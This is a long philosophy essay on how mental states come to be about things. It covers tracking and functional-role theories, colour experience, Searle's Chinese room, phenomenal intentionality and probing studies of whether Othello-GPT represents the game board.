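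The similarity rule doesn't apply to colour states, because Neander accepts that their similarities don't match those among reflectances. This is so even though colour states form an orderly system, in which purple lies between red and blue. Under the response rule, each colour state, such as the one produced by seeing a ripe tomato, therefore represents a reflectance property. Neander calls these properties "kolors" to leave open whether colour concepts and words such as "red" are also about them.

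Mendelovici and Bourget reply that kolors and the contents of colour experience can't be the same properties. The red that people see is more like violet than like yellow, but the kolor for red is more like the kolor for yellow than like the kolor for violet. They also argue that kolors leave out the bluish and reddish qualities that people find when they introspect.

Mendelovici and Bourget also raise an objection based on David Hume's example of a missing shade of blue. Neander introduced the similarity rule partly to explain how a state can represent something that the animal's ancestors never came across. Since the rule doesn't cover colour, the theory can't explain how anyone represents a shade of blue that never occurred while colour vision was evolving. Neander dismissed Hume's example as "too far-fetched to worry us", but Mendelovici and Bourget reasonably reply that some neon colours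 may well be real examples. Neander might do better to borrow Millikan's idea that a general rule gives each bee dance its content. Such a rule could connect every possible reflectance, including new ones, with a colour state without connecting similar reflectances with similar states.

Mendelovici and Bourget think colour experiences represent something like what Chalmers calls "edenic" colours, which are simple qualities that are exactly as they appear. Probably nothing has these qualities, so a tomato that looks red probably isn't red in this sense. The error would do little harm, because people would make it consistently and could still sort tomatoes by their apparent colour. But if nothing has ever had an edenic colour, no experience can track one, so a tracking theory can't give colour experiences these contents.

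This disagreement stems from a dispute about how to test a theory of content. Neander relies on the best scientific explanations of perception, and holds that a perceptual state can represent only what normally affects it. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that this principle already assumes a causal theory of content. They suggest that "representation" in cognitive science may differ from everyday aboutness, and that Neander may have explained only the former. Their own test combines introspection with the effects of a state on thought and action. It isn't neutral either, because it gives a lot of weight to how colours seem.

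### Colours as they seem

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to deny that the cup's colour is a reflectance. Perhaps blueness is a basic property of the cup that depends on its reflectance but is distinct from it. The experience could then track the quality that people see.

Pautz objects that the dependence would be strangely haphazard. The reflectance of the ball would give it a colour much more like that of the grapes, and nothing would explain why. He gives a similar example from speech. If a recording gradually lengthens the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of the voice, listeners hear "da" until the delay reaches about 30 milliseconds and then suddenly hear "ta". On this view, the sound itself would have to change abruptly at that point. The abrupt change is much more likely to be in the listener's brain.

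Bill Brewer replied that other properties are haphazard in this way, since an ugly painting can resemble a beautiful one more closely than two beautiful paintings resemble each other. Pautz answers that beauty may depend partly on people's emotional responses. *In Defense of the Armchair* contends that empirical arguments like Pautz's rely on premises rejected by naive realists, who hold that experience puts people in direct contact with the properties of objects. The preference for orderly theories is not a very controversial premise, but it isn't decisive. Tracking theorists have another reason to avoid basic colours. If the reflectance already explains the effects on the eye, it is hard to show that the visual system also tracks a further property, blueness.

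A related suggestion is that colours and tastes are dispositions to cause brain states. Blue and purple surfaces might then be similar because they cause similar brain states, which would match how similar they look. In Brown's collection, Pautz argues that tracking theories can't assign such contents. When a surface causes a brain state by reflecting light, its disposition to cause that state isn't a further cause, just as a pill's power to cause sleep isn't an extra ingredient. It is also hard to believe that the brain state evolved to indicate something as unimportant as a disposition to cause it.

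The remaining option is to deny that introspection reveals what colour experience represents. Mendelovici and Bourget respond that people can plainly tell whether they are thinking about a white beach or the inside of a volcano, and that in the same way they can tell that they are seeing simple colours. But knowing that an experience is of blue rather than red doesn't require knowing what blue is. Mendelovici and Bourget themselves allow that introspection may not reveal the deep nature of an intentional state.

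This is probably the tracking theorist's best reply, but it doesn't explain why blue seems simple when reflectances are complicated. Blue might seem simple because the visual system outputs only a result, without the steps that led to it. Similarly, people recognise faces without being able to list the measurements that distinguish them.

### Tracking representationalism

Some philosophers use tracking to explain consciousness itself. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, describe the version that Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan defend as a combination of three claims:

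1. What an experience is like consists in its representing a certain content in a certain way.
2. The way it represents this content is a physical or functional matter, such as whether the state can influence beliefs.
3. Representing a content consists in tracking something, or derives from it.

The claim about ways of representing explains why thinking about red doesn't feel like seeing it. One motivation for the theory is that experience seems "transparent". In Gilbert Harman's example, Eloise looks at a tree and tries to attend to her experience, but notices only features of the tree, such as its green leaves. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, thinks the best case for the theory concerns space. Even a hallucinated tomato looks round, so the person must be related somehow to roundness. Tracking would be a physical relation of this kind,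 because a brain state can have the function of tracking roundness even when nothing round is there.

The mismatch problem is much worse for tracking representationalism. A philosopher who uses tracking only to explain content can say that a blue experience represents a reflectance and that something else explains how blue looks, but a tracking representationalist has to explain how blue looks in terms of the reflectance. Pain is even harder to explain this way. If the quality of a pain in the thumb is a type of bodily damage, then, as Pautz notes, the same quality could occur in a corpse.

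Defenders often reply that the redness people see and a reflectance are one property, which seems like two because people have two concepts of it. The property seems to have nothing to do with light when they think of it as the redness they see, and nothing to do with experience when they think of it as a reflectance. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply works.

Ned Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment raises another difficulty. Everything on Inverted Earth has the opposite colour from its counterpart on Earth, so ripe tomatoes are green. Someone moves you there while you sleep and puts a device in your optic nerve that swaps the colours back, so you notice no change when you wake. After some years, the brain state that tracked red on Earth comes to track green. Some tracking theories therefore imply that tomatoes have come to look green to you without your noticing. Theories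 based on evolutionary function avoid this result, because your brain state evolved on Earth to indicate red, but they also imply that Swampman, who has no evolutionary history, has no experiences.

Pautz thinks that evidence about the brain can refute tracking representationalism, though intuitions about such cases can't. He imagines that you have a twin from a species that evolved with different wiring behind the eyes. You and your twin track the same reflectances, as two thermometers can register the same temperatures by different mechanisms. But the ball that looks blue to you puts your twin's visual cortex into a state more like the one the leaf causes than the one the grapes cause, and your twin sorts the ball with the leaf. In humans, similarities between brain states predict how similar colours look, so the ball probably looks greenish to your twin. But tracking representationalism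 implies that it looks the same to both of you.

Hilbert and Klein point out that two states can track the same property but carry different information about it. For example, one thermometer may read to the nearest degree and another to the nearest tenth. The twins' experiences might differ in this way. But Pautz can stipulate that the twins distinguish exactly the same reflectances and disagree only about which ones look alike.

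A philosopher who uses tracking to explain only content can accept this example and say that the twins' experiences represent the same reflectance but feel different. But the content of the experience then leaves out how the ball looks. Mendelovici and Bourget, who favour theories that derive content from experience, think that is what a theory of content should explain.

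## The Chinese room and the claim that aboutness needs consciousness

The puzzles about quus and colour concern which content a state has. A more basic objection is that tracking and functional role could not give a state any content at all. The best-known argument for this objection, the Chinese room, is about computers.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. Searle does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from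 a native speaker's.

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will say no, although the story doesn't mention this, and Schank's program could answer similar questions. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories. Searle uses the name "strong AI" for the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. He doesn't object to using computers to simulate thought, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares to simulating the weather.

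The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument allows that machines could think. Searle says that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same relevant causal powers as a brain. Whether other materials have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work without the chemistry of chlorophyll. He denies only that a program is enough by itself, because a program specifies how to manipulate symbols by their shapes, not what the symbols mean.

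### The systems reply

Critics most often answer that Searle is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. They say the whole system understands Chinese, even though Searle does not. This reply relies on functional role. If understanding consists in how states affect one another and lead from questions to answers, the part of the system that carries out the steps doesn't need to understand Chinese.

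Some functional-role theorists can deny that the room understands Chinese. Harman includes perception and action in a concept's role, and the symbol for "hamburger" never leads anyone in the room to eat one. The room is mainly a test of theories on which relations among symbols are enough for understanding.

Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and could even leave the room, but he still wouldn't know which character means "hamburger". Since there is nothing in the system that isn't in him, he concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

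Even if Searle memorised the program and still didn't understand Chinese, something inside him might understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jack Copeland's suggestion that parts of people's brains solve tensor equations when they catch cricket balls, though most of those people couldn't solve one. Something inside a person can therefore have an ability that the person lacks. David Cole and Ned Block argue that Searle with the memorised program would be like two people in one head. If someone asks him in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast, the answers will depend on the program and its data, not on Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with different memories and opinions from Searle's.

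Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and that whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He also argues that the systems reply would make the stomach a thinker, because someone could describe digestion as information processing. The stomach objection is weak because, however we describe digestion, nobody has shown that states of a stomach affect one another as beliefs about a story do. The objection about good answers is fair, but it doesn't show that there is no second mind. A defender of strong AI can restate the first premise to say that running the program produces understanding in something, not necessarily in whoever follows the rules. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is then no longer a counterexample.

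The remaining objection is the intuition that such a system couldn't understand anything. A 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich appeals to the same intuition. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. It is hard to believe that the stadium understood Portuguese. Cole asks us to imagine that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it just as hard to believe that together they understand English, even though they do. People seem to be poor judges of what a large system can do when they imagine being one of its parts.

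### The robot reply

Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese and propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. This reply relies on tracking theories or long-arm functional roles, because it adds causal links between the symbols and things like hamburgers. Stevan Harnad later called the lack of such links the symbol grounding problem.

Searle responds by imagining that he is inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back make the legs move, but he doesn't know this and just has more characters to sort. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

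A tracking theorist can object that what Searle knows doesn't matter. On a tracking theory, a symbol is about hamburgers because of how it depends on them, and nobody has to be aware of the dependence. The cells in a toad's brain that respond to prey don't know that their signals come from an eye. Jerry Fodor's reply in 1980 was more cautious. He agreed that a program is not enough and thought the right causal connections might give a computer beliefs, but he denied that connections running through a man in the robot's head were the right ones. This restriction seems unnecessary. If Searle follows the rules without mistakes, the robot's symbols depend on hamburgers exactly as they would if a chip did his job. A teleosemanticist might worry more about whether the symbols acquired functions through the robot's own learning or have only those its designers gave them.

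The systems reply and the robot reply work better together. Searle's ignorance seems to show that the robot understands nothing unless we add the systems reply. The robot reply is needed to determine what the symbols refer to, because the relations among symbols fit many different assignments of objects.

Searle accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to think it had intentional states. But he says we should give up this belief if we discovered that a man inside the robot fully accounted for its behaviour by sorting meaningless characters. However, neurons may fully account for human behaviour, and nobody takes this to show that people have no thoughts. Searle answers that brains, unlike programs, have the power to cause intentional states. He doesn't explain what that power is or why the robot's circuits lack it.

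By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room argument as a proof that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument, about understanding, doesn't directly support this. Someone could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness. The change reflects Searle's later view, shared by many others, that consciousness is what tracking and functional role leave out.

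### Why a state should be about anything

Suppose a robot has a state that meets every condition in both families of theories. Horses cause the state, learning selected it because it indicates horses, and it leads the robot to fetch a saddle. We can still ask why the state should be about a horse for the robot, and not just be a useful part of a mechanism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this objection against each family of theories. For functional-role theories, it is unclear why playing a certain functional role should make a state represent anything. Tracking at least connects a state with suitable things to represent, such as horses, but it is mysterious how this connection could let the subject reason about horses, notice by introspection that the thought concerns them, or have them in mind. Mendelovici calls this difficulty the "Real Problem", a name Woodward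 also uses in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*. Mendelovici accepts that causal relations can produce a kind of representation, but not the aboutness that people notice in their own thoughts.

A functional-role theory can answer part of the objection, because being available for reasoning and introspection is a matter of what a state does, and a functional role can include that. If the robot's state tracks horses, enters into its reasoning and leads it to report that it is thinking of a horse, the objector has to say what is still missing. The natural answer is that the robot doesn't consciously have a horse in mind. But a naturalist who thinks that aboutness doesn't require consciousness won't count this as a gap in a theory of aboutness.

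Even so, naturalists can't ignore the question. Boghossian required a naturalistic theory to state a condition that people can recognise as sufficient for having a belief. If someone can understand all the conditions on the robot's state and still reasonably wonder whether the state is about anything, the theory doesn't meet that standard, although it may still be true.

Some philosophers think consciousness explains aboutness better than tracking or functional role does, because they find it inconceivable that someone could have a reddish experience without representing redness. Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting them. When it looks to you as though something X-shaped is in a certain place, your experience is accurate if something X-shaped is there. Brie Gertler objected that this would also be true if the experience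 felt as it does because of what it represents. Siewert's examples make it plausible that experience and aboutness go together in perception, but they don't settle which explains the other.

### Aspectual shape

In the early 1990s Searle gave another argument for connecting aboutness with consciousness. People always think of a thing in some particular way, for example as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of an intentional state. In a simplified version by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument is:

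1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So all intentional states are either conscious states or dispositions to have them.

Searle supports the second premise by claiming that no unconscious physical or functional facts could determine an aspectual shape. But functional-role theories can distinguish two ways of thinking about one thing, as with HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, so Searle would have to show that an aspectual shape is more than a difference in role. Robert Van Gulick suspects that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already includes consciousness, and argues that aspectual shape may be explainable in other ways if it is defined more neutrally.

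Searle's conclusion also threatens much of cognitive science, because many of the unconscious states it describes as representations could never become conscious. Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that any account of "potentially conscious" that makes Searle's claim plausible also makes it harmless to cognitive science. Martin Davies suggested that Searle might be right about one kind of aboutness, while cognitive scientists rely on other kinds that don't depend on consciousness.

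### The hard and easy problems of aboutness

*Facing up to the problem of intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2023) centers on the idea that there are several kinds of aboutness. Mendelovici and Bourget call the problem of explaining the everyday kind, such as thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, "hard", by analogy with the hard problem of consciousness, because they see no clear way to solve it by current methods. They contrast it with three sets of "easy" problems, about the beliefs and desires that folk psychology posits, the representations that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists posit, and the odd logic of sentences that report mental states. In their view, naturalistic theories either address only the easy problems or assume, without good reason, that solving these would also solve the hard one.

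Morgan and Piccinini work in the opposite direction. They set consciousness aside and start from the representations that neuroscientists study. For example, the belief that a light is on and the desire that it be on both involve a representation of the light being on. In the belief, the representation lets a person act as though the light is on, and in the desire, it motivates the person to turn the light on. Morgan and Piccinini also require the vehicle to play a suitable functional role, because they think that theories based only on information and biological function count too many things as representations. They concede that even plants have representations in this sense, and conclude that more work is needed to identify a distinctively mental kind.

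This concession partly supports the objection, since it means that tracking plus some suitable role is not enough for a mental state. But Morgan and Piccinini expect the missing ingredient to be more specific neural representations and mechanisms, not consciousness. Plants give no reason to prefer consciousness, because they also lack the memory, reasoning and flexible planning that a more demanding functional role would include.

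Piccinini's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* answers Mendelovici and Bourget by denying that sufficiency is a separate problem: "Whatever explains intentionality is ipso facto sufficient for it." Piccinini concludes that a theory should concentrate on explaining particular features of intentionality, such as how thoughts affect behaviour and how people can think about things that don't exist. To explain the second, Piccinini proposes that the nervous system can recombine its representations and keep track of how far the result departs from its background simulation of the world. This might explain how someone can deliberately imagine a winged horse without making a mistake. Piccinini also argues that consciousness can't be the general explanation of intentionality, since much intentionality is unconscious.

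In the comments on Piccinini's post, Mendelovici agrees that a correct explanation would be sufficient, but says this doesn't show that any particular theory provides one. If researchers begin with unconscious states, they need to show that these have the same feature people notice in their conscious thoughts. Otherwise they may be explaining something else. Mendelovici and Bourget think it isn't enough to point out that unconscious states can also misrepresent, because a state could have such abstract features without intentionality.

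Mendelovici is right about the logic, but the same demand applies to her own view that conscious thoughts have an entirely different feature. If a conscious thought and an unconscious state both track horses, can both be wrong about them and can both guide a rider, we need an argument to show that only one is really about horses. The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. Piccinini accepted that a full explanation of conscious intentionality will involve consciousness, and Mendelovici suggested that everyone could leave open whether the conscious and unconscious features are the same.

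### Three versions of the phenomenal intentionality theory

Philosophers who think that aboutness comes from consciousness disagree about how much of it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a phenomenal intentional state as an intentional state that consciousness by itself constitutes, and distinguishes three claims:

- **Weak:** some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.
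- **Moderate:** every intentional state either is a phenomenal intentional state or gets its intentionality at least partly from such states.
- **Strong:** every intentional state is a phenomenal intentional state.

Most supporters hold the moderate view. The weak view isn't really a theory of intentionality, since it allows that many intentional states have nothing to do with consciousness. Even tracking representationalists accept it, because they think experiences are intentional states.

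Standing beliefs, like a parent's belief that a child needs collecting from school, are a problem for the other two views, because there seems to be nothing it is like to have them when they aren't in mind. Supporters of the strong view, such as Galen Strawson, David Pitt and Mendelovici, deny that standing beliefs are intentional states. Mendelovici still allows that people have them. *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* explains that, on her view, believing the Acropolis is in Athens is being disposed to accept that one represents this.

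On the moderate view, a standing belief can be intentional by being connected with conscious states. Searle takes a standing belief to be a disposition to have conscious thoughts with the same or a related content. An example illustrates Christopher Peacocke's objection to this approach. A man says he isn't sexist, and his conscious thoughts about women are all fair-minded, but he regularly treats women as less capable than men. It is natural to say that he has sexist beliefs, although he isn't disposed to have sexist conscious thoughts.

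Uriah Kriegel's version can deal with this man. Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and aware of all the other facts, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it, and this interpreter would take the man's behaviour into account. But the interpreter would presumably decide by looking at what the man's states track, what they do and how they relate to his conscious thoughts. If those facts already favour one content, it is hard to see what the interpreter's own consciousness adds.

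Scientists also posit unconscious states that are active at a particular time, such as representations of grammatical structure while someone listens to a sentence. Mendelovici thinks these represent only in the sense of tracking things. The exception is the perceptual states of a driver who gets home "on autopilot", which she thinks are probably conscious even though the driver isn't aware of them. Defenders of this approach point out that it need not conflict with the science, because everyone agrees that unconscious states track things and play functional roles. That seems right, but it also means that experiments on such states are unlikely to show which side is correct.

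It is unclear whether even conscious thoughts feel different enough to account for all their contents. Terence Horgan and John Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They say the two readings feel different, even if the words sound the same in one's head. Robert Wilson tried a similar exercise and reached the opposite conclusion. He had the thought that George Bush was President, along with images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive.

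Mendelovici proposed a case in which two people could have the same image and the same word in mind while thinking of different shapes. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million both look like circles. One person correctly uses the word "megagon" for figures with a million sides, and the other uses it for figures with a thousand. If their thoughts feel different, the difference must come from the contents. But it isn't obvious that they would feel different, and if they don't, the feeling can't determine how many sides each person has in mind.

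Mendelovici herself came to think that the feel of thought is too thin to provide all the contents people ordinarily attribute to it. On her view, a philosopher's passing thought about supervenience may contain only a sort of mental tag. The tag stands for the full idea because the philosopher would accept, on reflection, that this is what it means, but the thought does not intentionally represent the full idea. Critics object that tracking theories give colour experiences the wrong contents, and the strong view has a similar problem with many ordinary thoughts.

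### Naturalism and consciousness that reduces to tracking

Mendelovici and Bourget acknowledge that the phenomenal intentionality theory isn't naturalistic in the traditional sense, because it doesn't explain intentionality in physical or functional terms. They still think it is naturalistic in the sense that matters most, and suggest that naturalistic considerations may even favour it over tracking theories. Methodological naturalism does favour a theory that gives colour experiences the right contents, but tracking theorists dispute that introspection reveals what those contents are.

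Horgan and Tienson call the popular view that consciousness and aboutness are independent "separatism". Separatists often think that aboutness will be much easier to explain in naturalistic terms than consciousness. But if all aboutness comes from consciousness, physicalists can't fully explain aboutness without also explaining consciousness. That would be disappointing for them, but it is no reason to think the theory false. The theory also doesn't imply that consciousness is non-physical, although some of the arguments for it about rabbits and quus do.

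The phenomenal intentionality theory and a tracking theory could both be true. If all aboutness comes from consciousness, and consciousness is a kind of tracking, then all aboutness ultimately comes from tracking. The same reasoning applies if consciousness is a functional role. The two theories conflict only if their supporters also disagree about the order of explanation. Tracking representationalists such as Dretske and Tye explain consciousness by aboutness, and aboutness by tracking. They can't also explain aboutness by consciousness without circularity, though they could say that conscious experience and a certain kind of aboutness are the same thing.

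If consciousness is enough for aboutness and is itself a kind of tracking, then some tracking is enough for aboutness, however strange that seems. This possibility weakens the objection that tracking couldn't make a state about anything. Anyone who relies on the objection therefore needs a reason to think that consciousness is not a kind of tracking. The mismatch between reflectances and how colours look may provide one.

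### Unconscious machines, and conscious ones

The different versions of the theory have different implications for a machine that tracks things and reasons but has no conscious states:

| Version | Could the machine's states be about anything? |
|---|---|
| Weak | Yes, if tracking or functional role can also produce aboutness |
| Moderate, with Searle's dispositions | No, unless the machine is disposed to have conscious states |
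| Moderate, with Kriegel's ideal interpreter | Yes, but only in a derived way, if the interpreter would ascribe contents to them |
| Strong | No, though they could still track things |

The moderate and strong views are about actual intentional states, so they allow that other kinds of aboutness are possible. But both views would be false if someone built an unconscious machine with original intentionality, because its states would be actual. None of the views specifies which machines are conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of tracking might conclude that a machine with the right tracking states is conscious and so doesn't belong in the table.

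Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough to make a machine's words meaningful to it. Suppose a person who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs copies some. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Similarly, a conscious language model might produce sentences that mean something only to its readers. Krzanowski thinks meaning also requires "epistemic commitment", which involves having beliefs that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself.

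The example shows that a conscious being can produce symbols without understanding them, as Searle's room already did, since Searle is conscious throughout and understands no Chinese. But the copier still has thoughts and experiences about things, such as the pen and the shapes of the signs. The phenomenal intentionality theory implies that conscious states can be about something, but not that a conscious being understands every symbol it produces. So the theory is consistent with the example, and with a conscious language model whose experiences had nothing to do with the words it produced.

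A conscious state that wasn't about anything would be better evidence that consciousness is not enough for aboutness. Searle thinks there are such states, and gives undirected anxiety and depression as examples. Mendelovici disagrees, and holds that moods represent special emotional qualities that nothing actually has. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Woodward finds this hard to accept, since it implies that what grief feels like is only the representation of a quality that nobody has ever had. If Searle is right, a machine could be conscious and feel only a vague unease, without thinking about anything. The moderate view could still be true, because it implies that aboutness comes from consciousness, not that every conscious state is about something.

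## Othello-GPT and whether a network represents the board

Theories of content should apply to any system with inner states. Artificial networks make good test cases because researchers can read and alter every state inside them. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It predicts legal moves almost perfectly, although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether some of its states represent the board.

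### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns one probability to "mat", another to "banana", and so on through its vocabulary. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates the lists in a series of layers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes two steps in each layer. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list, so the list for "sat" might come to reflect that a cat is the subject. Further calculation then refines the list. These temporary numbers, called activations, are the most likely vehicles of any content the model has. The model also has weights, fixed numbers that determine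 how each layer calculates.

Training starts from random weights. For each of millions or billions of examples, the model predicts the next token in an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding that such a model only predicts tokens. The training goal explains how the weights got their values, but not what calculations the model performs.

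Researchers study these calculations with probes and interventions. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the activations alone, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. In an intervention, researchers change the activations partway through a calculation to see how the output changes.

### Finding a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change several squares, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

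Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Training reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The network could not have achieved this just by memorising games. A network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

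The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Nonlinear probes, which can do more complicated calculations, misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent at the same layer of an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by altering its activations in 1,000 positions until the probe decoded a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. Results were similar on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with errors falling from 2.59 to 0.06.

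*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe in this experiment might itself be working out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Linear probes for colour had failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so those probes would have had to reverse their answers after every move. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

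### Rules of thumb and coherent boards

A person can keep track of an Othello game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that it combines many local rules of thumb instead. One rule is roughly that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. Later layers correct the mistakes this rule sometimes makes. The researchers also listed 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal and, for about three-quarters of them, found a single unit in one of three layers that detects the pattern very accurately. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

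The network's rules of thumb mostly explain how it computes the state of the board and chooses moves, though people sometimes treat them as evidence that it has no model of the board. Human vision also estimates distance from several unreliable cues, and few people would conclude that it doesn't represent distance.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raised a different challenge, that predicting legal moves can be very weak evidence that a network represents the board. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore tested longer continuations. If two games lead to the same board, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If the boards differ, it should allow a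 continuation that is legal after only one of the games after that game and not the other. They also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could still complete a legal game.

They applied these tests to two networks that Li's group had trained, one on championship games and one on random games:

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
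| Treats two routes to the same board alike | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Share of real differences between boards that it detects | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Share of games it completes legally when 10 per cent of its moves are replaced at random | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Millière and Buckner cite this study, along with the report on rules of thumb, as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a single, globally consistent way of representing the board. The table supports that conclusion for the championship network but not for the network Nanda's group studied, which was trained on random games. That network seems to combine many local rules into a board that is almost always coherent.

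Probes can overstate how well a network represents the board. Nonlinear probes of the championship network classified roughly 90 per cent of squares correctly, yet the network failed to treat two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. This may be partly because experts avoid bad moves, so their games gave the network little basis for distinguishing bad moves from illegal ones. But whether a move is good, like whether it is legal, depends only on the board, so this can't fully explain the result in the first row.

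### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The original result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout and had very similar board features.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. They train a network further on small, artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world, which in Othello is the board. A network whose knowledge is organised around the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to give similar answers when the same next moves were legal, even if the boards differed. This suggests that what they learn about the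 board does not carry over easily to new tasks. It is weaker evidence about what they do when predicting moves, because the extra training may rely mostly on the final layers, which have to specify legal moves anyway.

Results from chess are mixed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and played against them, choosing moves likely to draw an illegal reply. Networks trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves more than 99.7 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but every network made illegal moves against these adversaries, and most did so in nearly every game against the strongest one. The board could be read from the activations with linear probes, but in most networks the probes' readings seemed to have little connection to the choice of move. The changes to the activations that would most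 improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move.

This is a good example of information being present without being used. However, the researchers probed only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. The Othello edits worked best when they began in the middle layers. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also describes other chess research in which editing the pieces did shift the predicted moves.

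In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one version could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that version's own probe, so the network did not keep two separate boards. In another experiment, the two versions had the same rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The directions in the activations that stood for the squares looked unrelated, but a single rotation lined them up almost perfectly. When the researchers applied a similar rotation to the activations for an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names.

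### Information, use and structure

According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of content have largely converged on two conditions for representation. A state must reliably carry information about a feature (the information condition), and the system must rely on that information (the use condition). Harding proposed in 2023 that researchers could test the first with probes and the second with interventions.

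Othello-GPT passes the probe test. By Dretske's strict standard, 99.6 per cent would not be enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that other theorists require only that a state make something more probable. A bigger difficulty is that the list of moves already determines the board completely, so the input carries all the information about the board that any later state could. The probes show that the network has converted this information into a form that is easy to use, which is why the probe's simplicity matters and why a comparison with an untrained network is necessary.

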